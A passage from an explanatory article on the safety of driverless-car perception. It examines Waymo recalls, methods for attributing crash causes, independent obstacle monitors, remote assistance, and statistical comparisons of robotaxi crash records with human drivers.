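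Other police statements soon contradicted this. Kang Jin-gi, who headed investigations at the local police station, said the machine was not an advanced robot with artificial intelligence and simply moved boxes onto pallets. According to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), an unnamed police official said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". Security video showed the man approaching the robot carrying a box, and the official thought this had probably triggered it. The Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* adds that early evidence pointed more to human error than to a machine fault.

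If the later account is right, the sensor detected a real box and the arm grabbed the man along with it. A machine that can only register boxes has no separate class for people, so it cannot confuse the two classes. The designers or the plant would then have made the fatal assumption that nobody would be within reach while the arm could move. Better training data would not have helped, because the robot had no trained detector.

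The evidence for every version of what happened is weak. All of it comes from police statements made in the first two days, and the most specific one came from an official who was not authorised to speak. The case shows how easily a machine can treat a person as part of its load, but it shouldn't count as an example of a learned detector giving the wrong label.

### Flood water and traffic cones

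Two Waymo recalls in 2026 show different ways a car can end up somewhere it should have avoided. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. It detected water that was potentially too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers 3,791 vehicles and describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on faster roads.

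The car had recognised the hazard, so training on more pictures of floods might not have changed its decision. Slowing down makes sense for a possible pedestrian because it shortens the stopping distance and makes an impact less severe. It helps less with water, because the depth is the same at any speed. The restriction to faster roads may also help explain the decision. Stopping for a false alarm is more dangerous in a fast lane, so a planner that takes this into account will require stronger evidence before it stops. Waymo doesn't say whether its software works this way.

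Perception may still have contributed. A camera or lidar mostly measures the surface of the water, but the car needs to know the depth. "Potentially" could mean that the software put the chance of deep water at 5 per cent or at 95 per cent. Continuing was plainly wrong if the estimate was 95 per cent. If it was 5 per cent, the estimate itself might have been the main problem, although even that probability would justify stopping if entering deep water is more than 19 times as bad as a needless stop.

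On the day of the incident, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. This immediate remedy narrows the operational design domain without changing how the car recognises water or decides what to do about it. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it submitted the filing on 6 May.

The construction-zone recall covered 3,871 vehicles and began with six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. In the 2 July version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo states that these cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo states that the software may have wrongly prioritised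 avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

The "and/or" in Waymo's description covers two different faults. If a car doesn't recognise a row of cones as a closed lane, it has a perception problem and might need more training examples of cones at night. If it recognises the closure but enters to avoid another hazard, it has misjudged which risk is greater. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* mentions only the failure to recognise closures and construction zones, which makes the case sound simpler than it does in Waymo's description.

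The number of cars doesn't strengthen the evidence for either cause. All of them ran closely related software, so one fault could cause similar problems in five or seven cars on a single day. For estimating how often the software fails, these events are much closer to two or three independent observations than to 13.

The remedy doesn't show which cause was responsible either. Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo installed software that recognises construction zones better, gives them a higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Slowing down is the intermediate response from the earlier calculation, and it does little harm if there is no construction zone. Waymo also became better at identifying planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. If its cars now stay out of construction zones, any of these changes could be the reason.

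In the incidents behind an earlier recall, Waymo's cars had also recognised a hazard and then made the wrong decision. According to NHTSA, they stopped for school buses but set off again too soon. The Tesla crashes in poor visibility involved detection failures, while the cause of the Zoox smoke incident is still unclear.

### How to tell a coverage failure from other failures

Engineers can separate these causes by replaying the recorded drive and changing one part of the system at a time. Uber did something similar after the Tempe crash when it ran the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version of its software, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. Uber reported that this version classified the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, predicted that she would cross and began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

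This shows that the sensors had recorded enough information to recognise her. It doesn't show which change made the difference, because the new version kept the tracking history, no longer suppressed braking and included other improvements. It also doesn't show that the new software would recognise another person with a bicycle, since the engineers had worked on it for six months with this crash in mind.

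A better test would start from the original software and make each replacement separately:

| What the engineers replace | What they conclude if the car now responds in time |
|---|---|
| The detector's output, with the true class, position and speed of every object | Perception contributed to the failure |
| The map, with a correct one | The map contributed |
| The rules for tracking and predicting movement | Prediction contributed |
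| The costs, priorities or braking limits | Planning contributed |

If the car still fails when its planner receives a perfect list of objects, more training data for the detector won't be enough to fix the problem. For the flooded road, engineers would replace the car's estimate of the water's depth with the measured depth. If the car still drove in, its planning would be at fault. For the Bay Area freeway, they would give the planner the true positions of the cones and the closed lane. If the cars then stayed out of the lane, recognition would have been at fault. If they still drove in, the planner's priorities would have been wrong.

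A perception failure can have causes other than poor training-data coverage. The engineers next have to check whether the raw sensor data contained enough information to identify the object, because more training examples won't help a detector find a person whom glare has erased from the image. If the information was there, they can count comparable examples in the training set. A low count suggests poor coverage, which they can test by training two copies of the detector, one with several hundred added examples of, say, people pushing bicycles at night, and the other with the same number of added ordinary street scenes. They then compare the two copies on new examples of people pushing bicycles at night, recorded in other places. If only the first copy improves substantially, the original data lacked adequate coverage of these cases. If neither improves, the cause may be wrong labels, a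 network too small to learn the distinction, or a loss function that gives the distinction too little weight.

The recorded crash itself should not be among the added examples, because it could then no longer serve as a test.

A replay also becomes inaccurate once the modified car brakes, because the car is no longer where the original was and the recorded images no longer show what its sensors would have captured. From then on, the engineers need a simulation, which relies on assumptions about how other people would have moved. They should also vary the scene, as Volvo did with its 20 versions of the woman's path, because a small difference in timing can decide whether a run ends in a crash.

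A crash can have more than one cause. Suppose a vehicle running the original software crashes in 90 of 100 variations of a scene. It crashes in 20 with correct labels, in 25 with the tracking history preserved, and in two with both changes. Correct labels alone prevent 70 crashes and the preserved history alone prevents 65. These add up to 135, more than the 88 that both changes prevent together, so no single percentage of the crashes can be attributed to perception. The engineers can still say which repairs would have worked, and in this example either one would have prevented most of the crashes.

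The Tempe crash may well have had this structure. If the detector had consistently classified the woman as a pedestrian, the system could have predicted her path across the road. A tracker that kept her earlier positions might have shown the same movement even as the labels changed, if it gave more weight to her measured motion than to the assumption that vehicles and bicycles follow their lanes. Uber changed the tracker to use both the class and all earlier positions, which makes the car less dependent on getting the label right.

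## Which safeguards work without having seen the hazard before?

After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its tracker so that a wrong label was less dangerous. This kind of protection also helps with objects the engineers did not anticipate. Other safeguards are designed to work without recognising the hazard at all, but each relies on an assumption about the world and fails when that assumption is false.

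### A simple monitor beside a learned driver

Koopman and Wagner's 2016 proposal divides the driving system into an actuator and a monitor. The actuator drives the car and may contain any amount of machine learning. The monitor checks the actuator's commands against a set of safety limits and brings the car to a safe state if a command would break one. Engineers can write the monitor as short, conventional software and develop it to the strictest level of ISO 26262. The actuator then needs less proof of safety, because its mistakes cause harm only if the monitor fails to catch them.

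A basic limit concerns stopping distance. If v is the car's speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration, the monitor should brake unless

gap to the nearest obstacle > v · t + v² / (2a)

At 15 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared, the car needs a gap of 22.5 metres. This stopping-distance rule follows by deduction and applies equally to mattresses, elephants and school buses. But it depends on using the right deceleration. On ice, where deceleration might be 1.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 82.5 metres.

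*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on such monitors, describes a similar rule for a mobile robot in a factory. The robot compares its braking distance with its distance from any obstacle its laser detects. This works on a factory floor, where stopping for every obstacle is acceptable.

A car with the same rule could hardly drive in traffic. If it followed another car at 15 metres per second with a gap of 15 metres, it would brake at once. Engineers can subtract the car ahead's stopping distance, which reduces the required gap to 7.5 metres if both cars have the same speed and brakes. This assumes the car ahead won't stop abruptly, as it would if it hit a stationary lorry. The right response also depends on what the obstacle is. As Ferreira and colleagues point out, an emergency braking system should stop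 for a pedestrian but may only need to slow slightly for a moving vehicle, and a simple laser signal doesn't distinguish the two.

A bigger difficulty is that the monitor needs the obstacles' positions, and traditional monitors generally treat the perception system's output as reliable. If the positions come from the learned detector and it misses a pedestrian, the monitor will approve a path straight through that person. To prevent this, the monitor needs its own way of finding obstacles.

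### Finding obstacles without naming them

Most things that a car must not hit are solid and rise above the road. A program can test for this without identifying the object as a mattress or a sofa. With lidar, it can fit a surface to the echoes from the road and treat anything well above that surface as an obstacle. Free-space estimation instead marks only the ground that the sensors have confirmed to be clear. The difference matters behind a parked van, where the sensors have found no obstacle but haven't confirmed that the road is clear.

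Two cameras side by side can also measure distance, because a nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one:

distance = f · B / s

Here f is the focal length in pixels, B the spacing between the cameras and s the shift in pixels. For cameras with 1,600 pixels across a 70-degree view, f is about 1,140. If they are 30 centimetres apart, an object 50 metres away shifts by about 6.9 pixels. An error of a quarter of a pixel changes the estimated distance by about 1.8 metres at 50 metres and by about 7 metres at 100 metres. The program also has to find the same point in both images, which is hard on the blank side of a white lorry.

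An occupancy grid combines such measurements over time. It divides the car's surroundings into cells, perhaps 20 centimetres wide, and stores the odds that each cell is occupied. Every measurement updates them:

new odds = old odds × P(measurement if occupied) / P(measurement if empty)

Suppose a laser echo from a cell is 7/3 times as likely if the cell is occupied as if it is empty. Three echoes then raise even odds of occupancy to about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93 per cent. A pulse that passes through the cell multiplies the odds by, say, 3/7.

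This formula treats the measurements as independent, which causes serious errors with glass. Most pulses that hit a clean pane head-on pass through it. After ten have passed through, the estimated chance that the cell is occupied is only 0.02 per cent, and further scans make this wrong result look more certain.

Low objects are hard to detect at a distance. A lidar with beams 0.4 degrees apart vertically leaves gaps of 35 centimetres between them at 50 metres, so a block 20 centimetres high can lie in a gap. If the program requires echoes from two beams, it is certain to get them only within about 14 metres. Lowering the threshold for what counts as an obstacle causes false alarms, because the fitted road surface is never exact. If the road rises half a degree more steeply than the fitted surface, the tarmac 50 metres ahead is 44 centimetres above that surface and looks like an obstacle.

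Other failures would remain even with perfect resolution:

| What is ahead | Why its shape misleads | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A plank with nails | It is nearly flat | Missed hazard |
| A missing manhole cover | The danger lies below the road | Missed hazard, unless the program also looks for holes |
| Tall grass or a plastic bag | It reflects light but yields on contact | False alarm |
| A pane of glass | Laser pulses pass through it | Missed hazard |
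| A raised forklift blade or a high trailer | The space beneath it is empty | Missed hazard if the program checks only near the ground |
| Deep water or wet concrete | Its surface is level | Missed hazard |

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) lists incidents in which robotaxis met some of these dangers on public roads. They got stuck in wet concrete and dragged downed power lines and emergency tape along a street. A check for solid objects gives no reason to stop for tape, which is too weak to damage the car. The car should stop because the tape marks an area to keep out of.

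A class-free check might have prevented another incident on their list. A robotaxi was following a bus with a joint in the middle. Its tracking system followed the front half of the bus and ignored the back half, although the sensors had detected it, and the car drove into the back. A monitor with its own lidar map would have registered something large and solid directly ahead, without needing to identify the two halves as one bus.

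Developers can also train a network to predict occupancy from camera images. The network needs no list of object classes, so it can mark a mattress as solid even if nobody has labelled one. But it learns what solid things look like from examples, and it can fail on an object that looks too different from those. A direct lidar measurement avoids this induction, but it relies on dangerous things being solid, opaque and upright, as most are.

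### How much a second channel adds

Suppose a car brakes if either its learned detector or its geometric check finds a hazard, and each misses 1 hazard in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both will miss 1 hazard in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000).

Now suppose that one hazard in 10,000 defeats both channels. Each channel then has 9 other misses per 10,000 hazards, and if those are independent,

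P(both miss) ≈ 0.0001 + 0.0009 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.0001008

or about 1 in 10,000. The pair is still ten times better than either channel alone, but it is 100 times worse than the first calculation suggests. The correlation between the two channels' misses is only about 0.1, so a dependence that might look negligible removes most of the benefit. Better training of the detector alone won't restore it. Cutting the detector's 9 other misses to a tenth would improve the combined result by less than 1 per cent.

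Two channels can fail together even if they share no components. Suppose 1 hazard in 100 is difficult for both, such as a person in black on a wet night. Each channel misses a tenth of the difficult hazards and none of the others, so each misses 1 hazard in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses among the difficult hazards are independent, both channels will miss 1 in 100 of those, or 1 in 10,000 of all hazards. Multiplying their overall miss rates would give only 1 in 1,000,000.

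Software engineers found this pattern in the 1980s. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification and ran a million tests. The versions failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Learned channels are less independent when they share training data. If a camera detector and a lidar detector both learned from the same drives through Boston and Singapore, an object that never appeared in those drives is new to both. Under shared labelling rules, an object that did appear may have been labelled "void" for both. Channels can also share a map, a clock or a mounting bracket, and dense fog degrades both cameras and lidar.

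A second network trained on the same data can still help, because the two networks don't necessarily learn the same features. Ferreira and colleagues write that an effective ensemble's members should be "good", "independent" and "sufficiently numerous". Independence is the hardest of these to establish. To show with 95 per cent confidence that both networks miss fewer than 1 hazard in 10,000, engineers would need to test about 30,000 independent hazards without both networks missing the same one.

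A car that brakes when either channel raises an alarm produces nearly as many false alarms as the two channels combined, unless the same harmless objects trigger both. Requiring both channels to agree would reduce false alarms, but then the car could hit someone if even one channel missed them.

### Monitors that check the detector's output

A runtime monitor can also look for signs that the detector is wrong, without locating the hazard. Some monitors check the camera image before the detector processes it, using a network trained to compress and rebuild ordinary street scenes. If the network rebuilds an image badly, the monitor treats it as unfamiliar. Others compare activity inside the detector with patterns recorded during training, or check its output for contradictions, such as an object that keeps appearing and disappearing in successive frames. Researchers have also used lidar to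 check the geometry of a camera model's output, and a second camera to find objects that the first camera's detector missed.

A consistency check could have helped in Tempe, where the labels began alternating almost four seconds before the impact. It would not catch the error if a detector labeled a mattress as road in every frame.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that current research doesn't show which methods work, because studies use different tests and get conflicting results. In an earlier comparison, Ferreira and others found several methods unsatisfactory, although the original papers had reported good results.

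Many researchers test whether a monitor detects unfamiliar images. But an unfamiliar image may be harmless, and the object detector can fail on a familiar one. The survey therefore recommends testing whether monitors detect the object detector's errors. Monitors that use softmax scores appear to be worse at detecting errors than at detecting unfamiliar images.

In theory, a reliable estimate of the detector's uncertainty would be enough to build a good monitor. But methods that provably give accurate estimates are too slow for a moving vehicle, and faster approximations aren't reliable enough for safety. One popular approximation, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same image through the network several times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measures how much the answers vary. Using ten runs takes roughly ten times as much computing as running the network once.

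False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. Researchers often report how many errors a monitor catches when it accepts 95 per cent of valid images. At 12 frames a second, such a monitor would reject 36 valid frames a minute. If the car responded only after three rejections in a row, and false rejections were independent of one another, it would respond needlessly about once every 12 minutes. A persistent cause, such as an unusual but harmless shadow, could make needless responses far more frequent.

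Later evidence is not much more encouraging. The methods tested on DriveOSS raised far too many false alarms. Tesla's degradation detection system, a runtime monitor in everyday use, warned late or not at all in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed.

A fair test of a safeguard has to include the rest of the car, because mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change how the car drives. One research group ran the same simulated drives with and without a monitor, which shows how many dangerous mistakes the monitor prevents and how often it interrupts the journey needlessly. In another study cited in the survey, simulation revealed safety violations that tests of the model alone had missed.

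Even a correct warning helps only if the car has a safe response. The car could switch to a simpler controller that doesn't need the suspect detector, but few controllers can drive through a city without learned perception. Developers therefore often rely on a human driver, who may not have time to react, or on emergency braking, which can cause a crash on a motorway. Smaller corrections are sometimes possible. For example, if a detector can't distinguish a car from a truck, the system could use the broader class "vehicle".

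### Keeping within the operating limits

Companies can avoid some hazards by restricting the operational design domain. Waymo did this when it kept its cars away from fast roads at risk of flooding while it worked on the software. A car restricted in this way doesn't need to recognise deep water, but someone has to predict where and when it is likely.

People enforce the limits of conventional machines. A pilot, for example, is supposed to avoid extreme weather. Koopman and Widen argue that a driverless vehicle has to enforce its own limits, so it must refuse to start a journey outside them and respond safely if conditions change on the way, such as in a sudden downpour on a day with a sunny forecast.

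Stopping safely can be complicated, but Koopman and Widen consider it even harder to recognise that the vehicle has exceeded its limits. Position, speed and time of day are easy to check. But a rule against driving through an active fire scene works only if the car recognises the scene or someone has marked it on a map. The network may not have learned to recognise what makes a situation dangerous, such as the meaning of emergency tape.

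Ferreira and colleagues conclude in their survey that monitoring the input works well if engineers have defined the domain clearly and the detector is reliably error-free inside it. Both conditions are hard to meet on a city street. Public evidence is also lacking on how often vehicles detect that they have left their domain.

Koopman and Widen cite a case that shows the harm weak enforcement can do. US regulators investigated collisions involving emergency vehicles and cars using Tesla's Autopilot, a pattern that came to include at least 14 crashes, 15 injuries and one death. The eventual recall didn't concern one reproducible fault. Koopman and Widen attribute the pattern to poor enforcement of both the operating limits and the drivers' attention, so the figures don't measure the effect of the limits alone.

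A car can enforce some limits gradually. If fog reduces the range at which its lidar detects a dark object to 42 metres, the highest safe speed under the stopping rule is about 16 metres per second (59 km/h), assuming a delay of half a second and gentle braking at 4 metres per second squared. Calculating this speed doesn't require identifying what might be hidden beyond that range, only a reliable estimate of the range itself. An estimate taken from reflective road signs would be far too high for a person in black.

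Stopping or pulling over can also cause harm. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, and Koopman and Widen note that a vehicle that stops to avoid a crash can block an ambulance or fire engine. One robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of the person, and then pulled over with the person trapped underneath. Pulling over is a standard safe response, but it is safe only if the space around and under the car is clear.

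Each new city also brings conditions that the old limits excluded. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo expands to 15 US cities and beyond, its vehicles keep encountering situations they have no prepared response for.

### Asking a person for help

When a robotaxi can't resolve a situation, it can contact a remote assistant, who looks at its camera images and gives advice. Koopman argues that robotaxis can't currently operate without such help except under very narrow conditions. He lists four conditions for it to work:

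1. The vehicle has to know when to ask. Koopman considers this a huge and unsolved technical challenge, because learned models tend to be overconfident in exactly the cases where they need help.
2. The assistant has to understand the situation. The live images may not show that the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile earlier, or whether a person on the ground tripped or was struck.
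3. The assistant needs enough time and control to solve the problem. Understanding a complicated scene can take tens of seconds or longer.
4. The company has to keep assistants' mistakes rare through training, qualification and monitoring, since the car may have no way to correct them.

Remote assistance offers limited protection against unknown objects because the car may not detect that it needs help. If a detector confidently labels a mattress as road, nothing triggers a request.

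Koopman says every robotaxi incident in the news is a failure of one of these four conditions. This is hard to test, because any mistake by the software counts as a failure to ask for help. For example, when the Waymo car in Phoenix hit a utility pole, one could say it should have asked, but Waymo described the fault as a low damage score for an object the car had detected.

Operators describe a modest role for their assistants. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of them are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. They answer specific requests from the software, which can reject their advice, but they don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that the average request takes "a matter of seconds" and that the car resolves the vast majority before an assistant answers. The tasks range from checking whether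 a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Waymo says the car handles collision avoidance itself. This division of labour is sensible because a car at 15 metres per second travels 75 metres during a five-second exchange.

Markey wrote to seven companies, and most gave similar accounts. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks have to remain safe even if no assistant responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. Motional says in its letter that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6 per cent now. That suggests the software has improved at avoiding these obstacles, although shares alone don't show whether Motional's cars need less help overall. Tesla goes furthest in allowing remote control. It says in its letter that its assistants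 can drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour (16 km/h).

None of the seven would disclose how often assistants intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo's published figures give only a loose upper limit on its rate. Its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour on average. If each request occupied an assistant for 30 seconds, 70 assistants working without a break could answer 8,400 requests an hour, about one for every 3 miles of driving. The true rate may be far lower, but the staffing numbers don't rule out frequent help.

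The senator's report also criticises connection delays, citing a median one-way delay of 250 milliseconds for Waymo's assistants abroad and 150 for those in the United States. At 15 metres per second, a car travels 1.5 metres in the extra 100 milliseconds. This would matter for remote driving, but much less for advice that takes several seconds to give.

A stronger criticism is that the cars don't always reject dangerous advice, although the companies claim they would. The Waymo car that drove past a school bus in January 2026 had followed an assistant's wrong answer. A car can check a suggested path against the obstacles its sensors have detected, but it can't check an answer that way if it asked the question because it was unsure. Koopman similarly argues that if the software is unsure of a traffic light's colour and the assistant gets it wrong, the car can't be expected to work out the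 right colour in time. The assistant in the January case was in Michigan, so an overseas connection doesn't explain the mistake.

Remote assistants can also fall behind when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's cars sent a "concentrated spike" of requests to confirm that it was safe to cross junctions with dead traffic lights. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance* reports that this caused a backlog and waiting cars blocked traffic. If 1,000 cars sent requests at the same moment and each took 30 seconds to answer, 70 assistants would need about seven minutes to answer them all, and many of the cars would have to ask again at the next junction.

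Koopman wants companies to plan for such surges, including those that a hurricane or earthquake would cause. More staff won't be enough if the same disaster cuts the connection. Koopman and Widen describe a mass stranding of robotaxis that was reportedly caused by a nearby concert overloading the phone network. A car that loses its connection has to use only its own sensors and software to find a safe place to stop.

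## How can anyone show that a perception system is safe enough?

A company could try to prove its driverless cars safe by driving them until the record looks convincing. If each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

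(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from ln 0.05, which is about −3. A detector that has found 300 wheelchair users out of 300 could therefore still miss 1 in 100. (The Hoeffding bound, which works for any error rate, would only limit the miss rate to about 8 per cent.)

Koopman and Wagner's 2016 paper on testing uses a target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a level familiar from aviation. By the 3/n rule, a company would need 3 billion hours without such a failure to show that it met this target, which would take a thousand cars driving day and night about 340 years. Even at that rate, a million cars that each drove an hour a day would have one catastrophic failure every 1,000 days on average.

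*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, uses a less demanding standard, the death rate on American roads of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour (40 km/h) would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person dies along the way, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

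### The premise behind the mileage

These calculations assume that the test miles are representative of future miles. A perfect record in dry Phoenix is weak evidence of safety in Boston in January. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, adds that every software update, equipment change and new service area can make past data less predictive. Waymo's problems with school buses in 2025, for example, got worse after a new software release.

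Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks, so each version drives 24 million miles. If nobody dies, the upper limit on a version's death rate, based on its own miles alone, is 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 11 times the human rate. Treating each version as entirely new is too strict, since most of the code and much of what the network has learned may carry over. But engineers who count miles driven by earlier versions need a separate argument that the new version behaves like the old ones wherever safety depends on it.

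### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's recalls show that its cars sometimes meet situations they can't handle. They still crash far less often than people do, which is the best evidence that a system with imperfect coverage can have good results. Waymo has analysed 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June 2026, on surface streets in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta:

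| Type of crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |

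The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's percentages and its figures for crashes avoided. The intervals follow from the counts, using the Poisson distribution and treating the human figures as exact. They allow for chance, but not for mistakes in the comparison.

Waymo's staff did this analysis, but they took the crash data from reports that the company must file with the US regulator, and they publish the data so that others can repeat the work. The figure for serious injuries depends on police reports, and Waymo marks a crash "unknown" in that category when it can't obtain the report. If three of the unknown crashes turned out to involve serious injuries, the reduction would fall from 95 to 90 per cent.

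The smallest improvement was in front-to-rear crashes, with 88 causing injury against an expected 169. These include other drivers running into a Waymo car, so needless braking could partly explain the smaller improvement, though the counts don't show that it does.

### How much depends on the benchmark

Waymo weights local crash rates by where its own cars drive to estimate how often people would have crashed on the same journeys. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If Waymo does 80 per cent of its driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs, its benchmark is 5.2 crashes per million miles, whereas people who do 80 per cent of their driving in the suburbs would average 2.8. The weighting is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on good data about where people drive.

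Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for injury crashes because people fail to report about 32 per cent of them to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 per cent instead of 82 per cent. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries, so its reductions in those crashes are probably understated.

The human benchmark can affect a reported reduction in crashes more than the car's own crash rate does. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Phoenix (0.56), but the human benchmarks are 6.71 and 1.95, so the reduction is 90 per cent in San Francisco and 71 per cent in Phoenix. Someone who saw only the percentages might think that the cars drove much better in San Francisco.

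The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Its preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Driverless-car companies had to report even trivial contacts, while people often don't report real crashes. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted "maybe" as yes, which raises the driverless cars' crash count.

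Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower (95 per cent interval 60 to 75 per cent). For crashes with non-fatal injuries, it was 81 per cent lower (68 to 89 per cent). By city, the difference ranged from 76 per cent lower in Phoenix to 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 3 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo's rate is based on only two crashes.

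Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers in San Francisco had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of the rate in Waymo's benchmark. They counted only crashes reported to the police and covered the whole urban area, without giving extra weight to the busiest streets. Waymo's rate of injury crashes in the city was still 76 per cent lower than their human rate. The two methods give very different rates for human drivers, but both show that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile.

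This check isn't fully independent, because the mileage comes from Waymo and the judgements about police reports are subjective. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference, since crashes without injuries were rarer too.

### Better than which driver?

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the 82% reduction in accidents mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking.

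Emergency braking is unlikely to explain that much. According to Waymo, it prevents about half of crashes in which a car hits the one ahead, and these are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would reduce the total by about 12 per cent. Waymo's largest gains are at junctions, with 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, also found that over 25 million miles Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims than vehicles in general, and 86 per cent fewer than the newest ones.

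The objection about drivers is harder to answer. Comparing the software with sober, attentive people would show how well it drives, but nobody has good figures for how many miles they drive. The average driver is the right benchmark for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, but a low one for a machine that can't get drunk. Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than human drivers have doesn't by itself make a deployment safe.

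Koopman uses a thought experiment to show why a low average death rate isn't enough. Suppose every car became autonomous and annual road deaths in the United States fell from 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims were children on school crossings, hit by speeding cars that had run a red light. Few people would accept that. He therefore wants separate limits, so that a low death rate can't make up for added danger to one group or for habitually breaking the law. He also counts blocking fire engines and passing stopped school buses as safety failures, even when nobody gets hurt.

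### Where the crash record runs out

Deaths are still too rare for a reliable comparison with human drivers. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so we would expect about 1.1 in 50 million miles. Waymo had none over that distance, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of the same result. Waymo's current total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure applies only to a record without deaths and uses the average fatality rate for all American roads. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result on deaths alone and counts them together with serious injuries.

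The company also cites a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars avoid mistakes that people make, but simulating crashes caused by human drivers can't show how often a learned detector would cause a new kind of crash.

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where it has driven too little so far, and the cities it covers get hardly any snow. Only two of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads. Nobody can tell whether two is a good result without knowing how far the cars drove on wet roads.

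The overall figures can also hide a gap in coverage. Suppose one in 100 of the pedestrian crashes expected from human drivers would involve a wheelchair user. Human drivers would then be expected to have about one such crash over Waymo's whole mileage. A fleet that hit wheelchair users twice as often as human drivers do would be expected to have about two, but would still have about a one in six chance of having none.

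None of this applies to other companies. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because US law doesn't require operators to publish their mileage and the others release little or none. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concludes that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers".

### Arguing from coverage

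Developers have to judge whether a new version is ready without waiting for crashes. They can divide the operational design domain into attributes, such as weather, light, road type, object class and how much of the object is hidden, and check which combinations their data includes.

Ten attributes with four possible values each give 4¹⁰ combinations, a little over a million. Testing them all is hardly practical, so engineers often test only every pair of values. There are 45 pairs of attributes with 16 combinations of values each, or 720 in total, and a few dozen well-chosen scenes can include them all. But a test set that covers every pair can still miss a combination of three values. For example, it can include wheelchair users at night, wheelchair users in fog, and fog at night, but no wheelchair user in fog at night.

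Testing one example of each pair also shows only that the detector can succeed. To put an upper bound of 1 per cent on the miss rate for every pair, the 3/n rule requires 300 independent successes for each, which means at least 4,800 scenes. Doing this for every full combination would take more than 300 million scenes.
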